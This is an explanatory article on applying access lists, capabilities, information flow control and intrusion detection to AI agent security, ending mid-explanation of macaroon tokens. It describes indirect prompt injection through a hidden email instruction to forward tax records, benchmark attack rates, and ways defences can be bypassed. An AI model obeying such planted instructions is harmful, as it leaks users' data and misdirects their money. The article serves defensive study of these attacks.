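# How rival computer security traditions are shaping AI agent safety

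## What are the four security traditions, and what did they disagree about before AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model completes a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tool calls. Each tool call is a request to run a specific operation, such as reading a file or sending an email. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result as text, which the model reads before making another call or stopping. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to search recent emails for mentions of an event, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. This one-sentence request leads to searches, reads and a write that the user did not spell out.

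Programs that act for people, with those people's permissions, are much older than language models. Security specialists began to argue about them in the 1960s and 1970s, when many users first shared one computer, and four traditions developed around the problem. An access control list is attached to a resource and specifies which principals (the people, programs or services in whose name requests arrive) may do what with it. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. (AI researchers use the same word differently, to mean a model's abilities.) Information flow control restricts where data may go after a program has read it. Intrusion detection monitors activity for signs of attack or misuse and raises an alarm. The liveliest dispute before AI agents was between advocates of lists and advocates of capabilities. The other two traditions started from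 problems that neither lists nor capabilities fully solve.

### An assistant, an invoice and a hidden instruction

Suppose a user has an assistant that can access her email, her documents and her bank's payment service. She asks it to summarise the day's email and pay an invoice she has already approved. One email contains an instruction to forward her tax records to an outside address, written in white text on a white background, which the model can read but she can't see. The assistant has to read that email to summarise it.

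If the assistant forwards the records, the sender has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that puts the attacker's instructions into text the agent reads so that the agent follows them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses a common narrower term, indirect prompt injection, for cases like this one, where the hostile text arrives through the agent's own tools. The attack can work even when the mail program, the document store and the model all run as designed.

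Christodorescu and colleagues explain why agents would lose too much usefulness if they ignored every instruction that the user did not type. Agents learn how to use a tool by reading its documentation, which consists of instructions from a third party. An agent summarising one software issue may also find that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to cover both. Whether such a change is welcome depends on where the new text came from and how far it moves the task. The researchers compare agents to web browsers, which routinely load code from strangers and contain it with sandboxes and rules about the code's source. Agents do not yet have equally dependable sandboxes or source rules.

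### Lampson's access matrix

Most later arguments start from a model that Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, described in *Protection* (1971). Designers first built protection into computers to keep one user's malice or error from harming another user. Lampson pointed out that programs need protection from each other for the same reasons. His model has objects (the things that need protection), domains (contexts with their own powers, such as a user or a running program) and a matrix A. The entry A[d, x] is the set of operations that domain d may perform on object x, so a request by d to perform operation a on x succeeds only if a is in A[d, x].

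For the email assistant, a small part of the matrix might look like this:

| | Inbox | Outgoing mail | Tax records | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, delete | send | owner, read, write | approve, pay |
| Assistant | read | send | read | pay |
| Accountant | none | none | read, write | none |

The assistant's row in the matrix grants more rights than the morning's job requires, because on other days the user has it answer letters and look up documents. Forwarding the tax records requires "read" on the records and "send" on outgoing mail, and the assistant has both, so the matrix does not block the attack.

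A real matrix is enormous and mostly empty, so nobody stores it whole. One option is to store each column with its object. The column for object x, called an access control list, contains the pairs (d, A[d, x]) for all domains d. The list for the tax records would name the user, the assistant and the accountant, with their permitted operations. The other option is to store each row with its domain. The row for domain d contains the pairs (x, A[d, x]) for all objects x. Each pair is a capability, and the assistant would hold four. Storing rows makes it easy to see everything one program can reach, while storing columns makes it easy to see everyone who can reach one file.

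Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add entries for it, so the user could grant the assistant "read" on a new folder. A "copy flag" on an entry lets its holder pass that access on. Lampson included the flag because a domain could not otherwise stop a badly tested subordinate program from giving access away.

### Are lists and capabilities the same thing?

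In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, who had all worked on capability systems, argued that lists and capabilities differ in more than how they divide up one table. They called the belief that the two are equivalent the Equivalence Myth, and thought it a severe misunderstanding that hid the benefits of capabilities. The security researcher David Wagner went on record in the paper as a former believer. Their central point is that the matrix shows permissions only at one moment. Two systems with identical tables can later behave quite differently, depending on who may change the entries and on how a program refers to the things it uses. Lampson had included rules for changing the matrix, but most people who taught it remembered only the table.

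In a list system, the permission is stored with the file, so the assistant needs a separate way to identify the file it wants, usually a name. The system then checks whether the assistant, or the user whose account it runs under, is on the file's list. The name and the permission come from different places, and in the example the name can come from a stranger's email. In a capability system of the kind Miller and his co-authors defend, a request must contain the token itself, so the words "tax records" in a message are not enough to open the file.

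An ordinary Unix system shows the difference. When a program opens a file, it passes the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request depending on who is running the program. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority. Authority is the set of effects a principal is able and permitted to produce, and it is ambient when a program can use it in any request without saying which grant it relies on. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone they recognise. Systems with ambient authority are where one usually finds what Norm Hardy in 1988 called the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

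Lists also tend to be coarse. Somebody has to update every list when the set of principals changes, and programs start and stop all day, so in practice list systems give every program a user starts all of that user's permissions. Capability systems can give each running instance of a program its own tokens. The user could then start that morning's run with only two, one for reading today's messages and one for paying this invoice. The hidden instruction would fail because the assistant could neither read the tax records nor send them.

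This result depends on the user, or the software she relies on, granting only narrow access. An assistant that holds a token for the tax records all day can misuse it as easily as one whose name is on the access list. The paper concedes that no security model prevents people from writing bad programs.

The paper's claims also differ in strength. Of the properties it uses to compare the models, only one is logically impossible for lists, namely that pointing at a resource always conveys the authority to use it. The coarse treatment of programs was a feature of the list systems the paper's authors knew in 2003. They acknowledge in a footnote that Lampson's own design allowed a domain to be a single process. A list system that gave every run of an agent a fresh identity would therefore meet part of their objection.

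Critics of capabilities also had serious arguments, the best known of which W. E. Boebert made in 1984. He considered military secrecy rules, under which a program may read only at or below its own clearance and write only at or above it. Suppose Alice, a program with low clearance, holds a capability to write to a low-level memory segment and stores a copy of that capability in the segment as if it were data. Bob, a program with high clearance, may read the segment and so obtains the capability. Bob can then read a secret and write it where Alice can read it, which breaks the secrecy rules. Later authors cited the argument as proof that capability systems cannot contain the spread of authority.

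Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only where a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Most capability operating systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, keep the two separate. If Bob is allowed to read data but not capabilities from the low segment, he finds nothing there he can use. They grant that Boebert's result holds in any system that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. Systems in which a capability is just a string of bits are therefore at risk, although the designers of some of them solved the problem. This concession has become important because the access tokens of today's web services are strings of bits that a language model can read and write as text.

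The other standing complaint was that capabilities could not be revoked. An owner can remove an accountant from an access list by editing the list, but a token stays with its holder. In 1974, David Redell described a solution that uses a forwarder, a small object that passes requests along. The user gives the assistant a token for the forwarder instead of the real token for the payment service, and keeps the ability to switch the forwarder off. When she does so after the invoice is paid, the token stops working for the assistant and for any other program the assistant has passed it to.

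*Capability Myths Demolished* did not quickly persuade the security community. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper, and invited readers to discuss "our failure to convince". Twelve years later, on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter praised the paper's points but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit" because it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to extensions of the basic model. Frantz (2015), in a reply also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, admitted to "an overtone of annoyance that these myths persist". Leichter has a point about revocation, since the forwarder is built from capabilities and the original token remains permanent. But the builders of capability systems had known the technique for decades, so it was not a late fix.

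Access control lists kept a practical advantage throughout. An administrator can check who has access to the tax records by reading one list, and most of the names on it belong to people she knows. Miller and colleagues accept that this is the list model's appeal. That appeal weakens when the names belong to short-lived programs.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Lists and capabilities are both useless if a program can go around them. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted single computers to serve people with different security clearances, and it asked a panel for a research plan. The usual defence at the time was to put a barrier around the machine and require the same high clearance of everyone inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered a malicious user with a legitimate account, a threat this defence ignores. Teams hired to break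 into systems of the day had succeeded every time, and the panel thought that even a failed attempt would leave a system's security unknown.

The panel's proposal was the reference monitor, a component outside the programs it guards that checks every request they make against a policy. Anderson sets three requirements for any working version:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every request, without exception.
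- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The report applies these to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted for the user, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and outsiders had already broken it several times.

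A monitor can consult lists or tokens, so the idea is compatible with both sides of the dispute described above, but its origins are closer to the token side. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) traces the concept to the work of Lampson and others on "capability models". The volume also recommends hardware that gives each program a table of the things it may reach, which is close to a row of the matrix.

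The monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. This includes the hardware and usually much of the operating system. Designers try to keep the trusted computing base small because each added part could fail.

Two principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, complete the common vocabulary. Least privilege means that each program and user gets only the authority the task needs. For the assistant, that is the authority to read the day's messages and pay one invoice. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because if the user withdraws payment rights at noon, a remembered approval would still let a payment through at one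 o'clock. They added that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents make the source harder to define, because the request to forward the records comes from the assistant but was prompted by a stranger.

Christodorescu and colleagues use these terms to explain what is new about agents. If only the model's training to disregard hostile text protects the tax records, the model is part of the trusted computing base. If a monitor correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other one per cent. They compare such a monitor to a memory chip that only probably blocks data from running as code, and they suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. Putting the monitor outside the model removes that weakness, but it would still let the assistant send out the tax records if the policy allowed it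 both to read them and to send mail.

### Leaks after permission, and attacks that get through

Information flow control begins with that gap. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. The customer has granted access, so the service breaks no access rule if it passes the data to its owner, and a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson listed ways the data could escape, including a file in the owner's directory, a message to another process, and the bill for the service, whose figures could encode a few bits of the data. The service could also vary its load on the machine so that a cooperating program could read the data by timing the slowdowns. He required that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined, since otherwise it could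 leak the data. Researchers then turned to labels, which record how secret data is or how far its source is trusted, and Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice gave the mathematics for combining them. For the assistant, a flow rule could permit reading the tax records and sending mail, but forbid emailing anything from the records to an outside address. A payment could leak data in the same way as Lampson's bill, because it usually carries a reference field that could hold a few digits of a tax record.

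Intrusion detection assumes that some attacks will succeed whatever the designers do. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early form of this idea, which they call "compromise recording": a good padlock on a flimsy cabinet will not stop a thief, but the owner will find the cabinet damaged. They doubted that it suited computers, where a clever intruder can erase the traces. But James Anderson, of the Air Force study, wrote a further report in 1980 on monitoring for threats (listed in the archive *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*), and Denning published a general model of detection in 1987. A detector watching the assistant might flag that it had never before sent an attachment to that address, or that a request for a summary had led to a search for tax files. The alert may come too late to recall the email, but it can still stop the next one and give investigators somewhere to start. A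 lack of alerts does not prove that no attack occurred, just as a failed break-in did not prove to Anderson's panel that a system was secure.

The four traditions lead their practitioners to ask different questions about the same system:

| Tradition | Question its practitioners ask | Applied to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access control lists | Who is making this request, and may they? | Is the assistant on the list for the tax records? |
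| Capabilities | Which grant of authority does this request use? | Did anyone give this run a token for the records? |
| Information flow control | Where may this data go next? | May text from the records leave by email? |
| Intrusion detection | Does this activity look like an attack? | Why is a summary task opening tax files? |

These are tendencies, and real systems mix them. Lampson described the most common mixture in 1971. When a program opens a file, many systems check a list once and return something very like a capability, which the program uses for every later read. Tallam's design for company agents draws on more of the traditions. Authority shrinks each time one agent delegates to another, as capability theory prescribes. An agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session, and the system keeps a tamper-evident record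 of each decision.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

Much of the evidence on how well these remedies work with agents comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. Tallam describes it as a dynamic environment with realistic email, banking and travel tasks, where researchers can test both injection attacks and defences. The agent uses simulated tools to carry out a user's task. In the attack trials, some of the text it reads contains an instruction with a different goal.

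The two most important figures are task success, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and attack success, the share of attack trials in which it carries out the planted instruction. Suppose researchers run the assistant through 100 such mornings. If it delivers the summary and pays the invoice in 80, task success is 80 per cent, and if it forwards the tax records in 15, attack success is 15 per cent. Both can happen in the same run if the assistant completes the user's tasks and also forwards the records.

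Attack success and task success mean little on their own. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success of zero but is useless, so any claim that a defence "stops" prompt injection should also report task success. Task success can be measured with or without an attack under way, and a defence can lower either result. Attack success also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that defences which rely on the model to spot and ignore hostile instructions can still fail against attackers who adapt to them. Low attack success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weaker evidence for that kind of defence than for one that removes the assistant's access to the tax records.

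## Who is the agent, and what is it allowed to touch?

Designers built access control lists for people and for programs that change slowly. To add an agent to such a system, an organisation registers it as a new kind of principal, with an identity, a list of permissions and an owner responsible for it. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body that maintains login standards), treats much of this as familiar work. An agent that requests data from a service is a client program, and web developers have been authenticating those for years. But an ordinary app gets its instructions from button clicks, while an agent has to infer what its user has authorised from a typed sentence, a forwarded thread or a scanned invoice. The same agent may also act differently on two runs of the same task, so its identity is a weaker guide to its behaviour.

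The owner's duties include retiring the agent, which South compares to an employee leaving a company. The company has to delete the agent's identity and remove it from every access list. If it only cancels the agent's current credentials, the registration and list entries remain, and an intruder could use them later.

### From login to log entry

Suppose the assistant from the earlier example is about to pay the approved invoice. It will probably use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to her account without handing over her password. The request goes through five steps:

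1. The assistant presents a credential that shows which program it is, and the user logs in to show who she is.
2. The user delegates some of her authority. A login server lists the scopes the assistant wants, such as "make payments". A scope is a permission that the service's developers defined in advance. If she agrees, the server issues an access token, which the assistant attaches to its requests.
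3. A checkpoint in front of the payment service intercepts the request and sends the details to a policy server, which looks up the rules for this user, this agent and this operation.
4. The policy server answers "permit" or "deny", and the checkpoint forwards the request or refuses it.
5. The checkpoint logs the time, the operation, the decision and the names of the user and the agent.

The checkpoint and the policy server together act as a reference monitor, as long as there is no other route to the payment service.

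The log entry can name both the user and the assistant only if the token does. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service. Under impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the service can't tell whether she or the assistant is making the call. Under delegation, the token names the user as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", for actor. South reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them herself.

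The policy server in step 3 may apply role-based or attribute-based rules. With role-based rules, an administrator gives permissions to a role such as "bookkeeper", and everyone with that role has them. Attribute-based rules depend on facts about the request. For example, a rule might let an assistant pay an invoice only if the assistant's owner has approved it, the payee is an existing supplier and the amount is under £500. This would stop many fraudulent payments if someone keeps the supplier list accurate and the assistant can't edit it. Roles take less work because companies have already defined them for their staff, so companies may be tempted to give the assistant its user's role.

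### When the assistant inherits the whole role

An assistant that inherits its user's role can also delete email, approve invoices and, because the user owns the tax records, let other people read them. A hidden instruction could make the assistant approve and pay a false invoice, give a stranger access to the tax records, and delete the email that contained the instruction. Each request would come from an authenticated program with a valid token, and the policy server's rules would permit it. If the tokens used impersonation, the log would show that the user had taken these actions herself.

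Many companies do something close to this. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, they typically set up an agent with every credential its role might need for any task. Excess permissions also come from third-party packages. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent "skills", which are reusable bundles of instructions and code, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, had more privilege than the user's task required. The software used to build agents does little to compensate. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks and found that developers can choose which tools the model sees, but that by default nothing checks whether a particular call to one of those tools is authorised.

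Narrower scopes would help, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope specifies a kind of operation without its details. Although the user approved one invoice, a "make payments" scope covers any amount to any payee. From the token alone, the bank can't tell the payment she wanted from any other the scope allows.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

More information disappears when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the assistant (A) hands the invoice to a bookkeeping agent (B), which calls the bank's payment service (C).

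| Hand-over | What the next party receives | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| User to A | A token with the scope "make payments" | Which invoice she approved |
| A to B | A new token naming the user and B, with A as an earlier actor | Proof that A really handed over this job |
| B to C | Whatever credential B's developers arranged | The user's name, A's name or both |

A's name can survive the second hand-over because "act" fields can be nested. But under the token exchange standard, a service bases its access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as background information. So a bank that follows the standard can't refuse a payment on the grounds that a compromised A started the chain. The third hand-over is even less settled. South notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, covers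 the link between the agent and a tool server, but the server's own login to the platform behind it often relies on custom code.

Several engineers have proposed repairs to OAuth through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve the chain, including showing all of it to later services and showing them only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the record of who acts for whom consistent across the different types of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) would add evidence of the user's consent. All three are individual drafts, so services don't have to adopt them.

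Authority should also narrow at each handoff, since B needs permission for one payment and A may have permission for many. A can ask the login server for a narrower token to give to B, which adds some delay, or it can use a type of token that its holder can narrow without asking. Withdrawing authority is harder, because B may still have a working token after the user cancels A's access. South considers this problem largely unsolved. The white paper suggests limiting tokens by number of uses as well as by time. Limiting a token to one payment limits the damage even if the cancellation arrives late.

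### Fitting the rules to the task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege applies to an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what details it may fill in, how much data the tool returns, and what any sub-agent receives. An administrator can't write rules this detailed for every sentence a user might type, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically.

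In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and the user's address book, but never the text of incoming email. For each operation, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets patterns that the details must match, and gives a human-readable reason. When the task was to answer urgent work emails, for example, the policy allowed the agent to send colleagues mail from the user's address if the subject line contained "urgent", and forbade deletion. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, so a hidden instruction can't override the check.

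Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this system, called Conseca, on 20 invented office tasks, using Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes. They also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to do what her urgent emails requested. One planted email is little evidence about security, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an agent under an attacker's control could produce a harmful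 result by combining actions that each appear harmless when Conseca checks them.

Conseca also struggles with requests such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", because the policy writer sees only trusted text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy only lets the agent find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

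Progent treats these two proposals differently. If the new policy only allows tool calls that the current policy already allows, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares the policies instead of the language model. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent needs permission to send email, and even a policy-writing model that is fooled by the instruction can only request that permission.

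Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that task success held up on both. These runs assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. That made the test demanding, but it also meant that the results depended on the model writing sensible rules and not on the guarantee against unapproved expansion. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it has seen any hostile text, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and removed unsuitable rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions that would need such a review.

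*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish, rather than asking a model to write rules. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make, and a solver picks the scopes. It has to choose because many calls work under more than one scope, as 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar do. The solver adds up the number of operations each selected scope unlocks, and finds the selection with the smallest total that still covers every call in the plan. The user then approves the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before passing it on.

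The check added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. Asking a language model to choose the scopes instead took much longer and gave worse answers. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, unlocked 3 to 12 per cent more operations than necessary on average, and the worst unlocked more than twice as many on tasks that involved several applications. Zhu and colleagues also ran their solver on connectors, the links that ChatGPT and Claude offer to outside services, and found six with excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions that needed 32 operations, but it requested access to 50, including some that change and delete email.

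MiniScope offers no protection within a scope that the user has already granted. If she has let the assistant send mail during this session so that it can answer a colleague, it can follow a hidden instruction to email a stranger without asking her again. "Least" privilege can also be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two different sets of permissions can each be enough for a task, with no permission that could be removed from either. In such cases MiniScope chooses the set that allows fewer operations, although a user might well prefer ten harmless operations to one dangerous one.

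The three systems are hard to rank because each team measured something different. Tsai and Bagdasarian counted completed tasks, Shi and colleagues used public attack benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and the clicks of simulated users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* criticizes the field's lack of agreed criteria and recommends reporting wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

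### Approval by habit

These systems refer difficult cases to a person. In one of MiniScope's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, but the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope detects the added step and prompts the user to grant full access to her Gmail. The defence works if she questions why a reply requires permission to delete.

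Many users would probably approve a dangerous command when prompted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, uses the term "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure proves little by itself. In a more telling experiment, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

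Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but that would have been true from the start, so it doesn't easily explain the decline over a session. Users of Claude Code do reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of requests for individual permissions. They may review plans more carefully because they can understand them, or they may have more opinions about plans.

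*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. This is a problem for any system that uses past approvals to decide what to allow next. It also limits what Progent's perfect score under human review shows, because that reviewer examined every expansion carefully and few of Anthropic's testers were that careful.

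### What nobody can settle in advance

Even a user who reads every prompt faces difficulties that come from the way agents work, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a November survey of the field. The plan is usually incomplete when the user grants permission, because the agent needs some access to find out what else it needs. The survey suggests approving limited exploration first and any further access later.

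The permissions an agent needs also depend on which plan it chooses. An agent could prepare a report on its own machine, or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. MiniScope would find the smallest set of permissions for either plan, but it wouldn't identify the first plan as the one that needs less. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look first for a good enough plan that requires only permissions the user has already granted. Agents don't reliably do this unprompted. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that they frequently choose tools with more privilege than the job needs.

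Another difficulty is that text can legitimately influence a decision it has no authority over. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user allows the agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, which settles a question the user left open. A retrieved document then contains a request to copy in Bob, which would extend the permission. The distinction can be harder to apply in other cases. An email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account looks like a fact about the supplier, but acting on it redirects the money. An access list records who may make payments, but not whose word the assistant may take about where the money goes.

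Delayed and parallel actions are also a problem, because they can take effect after the approval behind them has ended. Suppose an agent with permission to buy one item gives the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A retry after a timeout can have the same effect if the first order went through. Database engineers prevent this by attaching a fixed identifier to each order, so that the shop recognises a repeat. But an agent may respond to the timeout by rewording the order or trying a different shop, and then the identifier no longer matches. Revoking the agent's permission stops further attempts but doesn't cancel an order already on its way. *CreepScope* (2026) measures a related problem, authority that an agent can still use after it no longer needs it. For example, an assistant may keep its payment token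 for hours after paying an invoice, even if every call passes its check.

Restrictions can also get lost when software converts a policy into a credential. A user may permit sending one summary to Alice, and the system may record this correctly but then issue a token that allows sending any mail. The mail service will accept that token and deliver the summary to anyone. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of its possible effects, which a checker could compare with the approved policy. Someone would have to update the description whenever the tool changed.

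### The case for identity and logs

Supporters of the list approach can answer that identity remains useful even when prevention fails. If the assistant has its own identity and leaks the tax records, the company can see which agent did it and who delegated the authority. It can then suspend that agent and search for everything else it did. If the assistant shares the user's identity, the company may have to suspend her account and can't easily separate her actions from the agent's.

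Companies already run login servers, staff directories and access reviews, and South describes how to extend them to agents. For example, a gateway can check a token that names both the user and the agent, then pass the request to an older system that accepts only a simple key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, likewise proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. South considers current methods adequate for one agent using several tools inside a single organisation, but says they leave large gaps once agents cross between organisations. These methods also do little for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. Such an agent works inside the user's logged-in session, so the website has no separate agent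 identity to check or record.

Where the logs do work, they record who made a request and on whose behalf. In the running example, a complete entry for the forwarded tax records would name the user and her assistant, but not the stranger who wrote the instruction. To find him, an investigator would also need a record of what the assistant had read.

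## Whose authority is the agent using when it acts?

A log can list the right user and agent for a request even when that request served a stranger. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same kind of failure in a much simpler program. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a FORTRAN compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The trouble developed in five steps:

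1. Tymshare's engineers made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote them to a file called STAT in the system directory SYSX, where the compiler itself was stored.
2. So that the compiler could update STAT, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
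4. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence. The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject every file in SYSX either, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

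He attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer who ran it lent it his authority, and the licence added Tymshare's. The compiler should have used the licence only for the statistics and the customer's authority only for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was relying on when it asked to open a file. This is the ambient authority that Miller and his co-authors later criticised.

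Tymshare first added a way for programs to "switch hats", so that the compiler could open the output file with the customer's authority alone, and a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and things other than files needed protection too. The rule for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "and"s and "or"s in it.

### A grant for one invoice

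Hardy's preferred remedy was capabilities. Tymshare would give the compiler a token for STAT, and the customer would pass it a token for his output file. The compiler would use one token or the other for each write and would not need file names. A customer without a token for BILL could not make the compiler write his output there.

The user in the running example could likewise give her assistant a token for a single payment:

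| Term of the grant | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Pay |
| Invoice | No. 1042 |
| Payee | The supplier's account on file |
| Limit | £480 |
| Number of uses | One |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |

If a hidden instruction tells the assistant to pay someone else, the bank refuses because the token covers only one payee, unlike a "make payments" scope. Some payment companies already sell something similar. The news report *Agents Open the Wallet* says Stripe's toolkit for agents can issue single-use virtual debit cards. If such a card works for any payee, an attacker could still take one payment.

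Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a company that makes security software, compares the two approaches using sets. An agent connected to a file store, a database, an email account and a command line normally has the union of their authorities, A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ A₄, which grows with each new service. Text from any one of them can therefore trigger an action in any other. Semgrep proposes that an agent should request authority for each task and receive only the intersection G ∩ R ∩ P, which further conditions can narrow but not widen. Here G is what the service offers, R is what the agent requests and P is what the policy allows.

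In Semgrep's example, a user asks for a summary of the first quarter's reports. The agent requests permission to read that folder for five minutes, then finds a report telling it to delete all files. The server rejects the deletion because the agent has no token for it. If the agent had read the hostile report before requesting permission, it might have requested far more access, with only the policy P to limit it. Semgrep also suggests introducing the scheme in phases. In the middle phase, a call without a token falls back on the agent's old ambient authority, so an attacker can bypass the scheme by getting the agent to omit the token.

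### Tokens that their holders can only narrow

Macaroons are tokens that let the assistant hand the payment to a bookkeeping agent, with tighter limits than its own, without contacting the bank. Arnar Birgisson, Joe Gibbs Politz and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). The tokens rely on HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the key or work out the key from the code.

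The bank keeps a secret key K. It issues a token with an identifier n and the signature

s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

Anyone who holds the token can add a condition c₁, such as "only to this supplier". The old signature serves as the key for the new one and is then discarded:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

A second condition, "only invoice 1042, up to £480", gives s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). The assistant might add a third, "before 5 p.m.", and send the bookkeeping agent n, the three conditions and s₃. When the payment request arrives, the bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request meets every condition.

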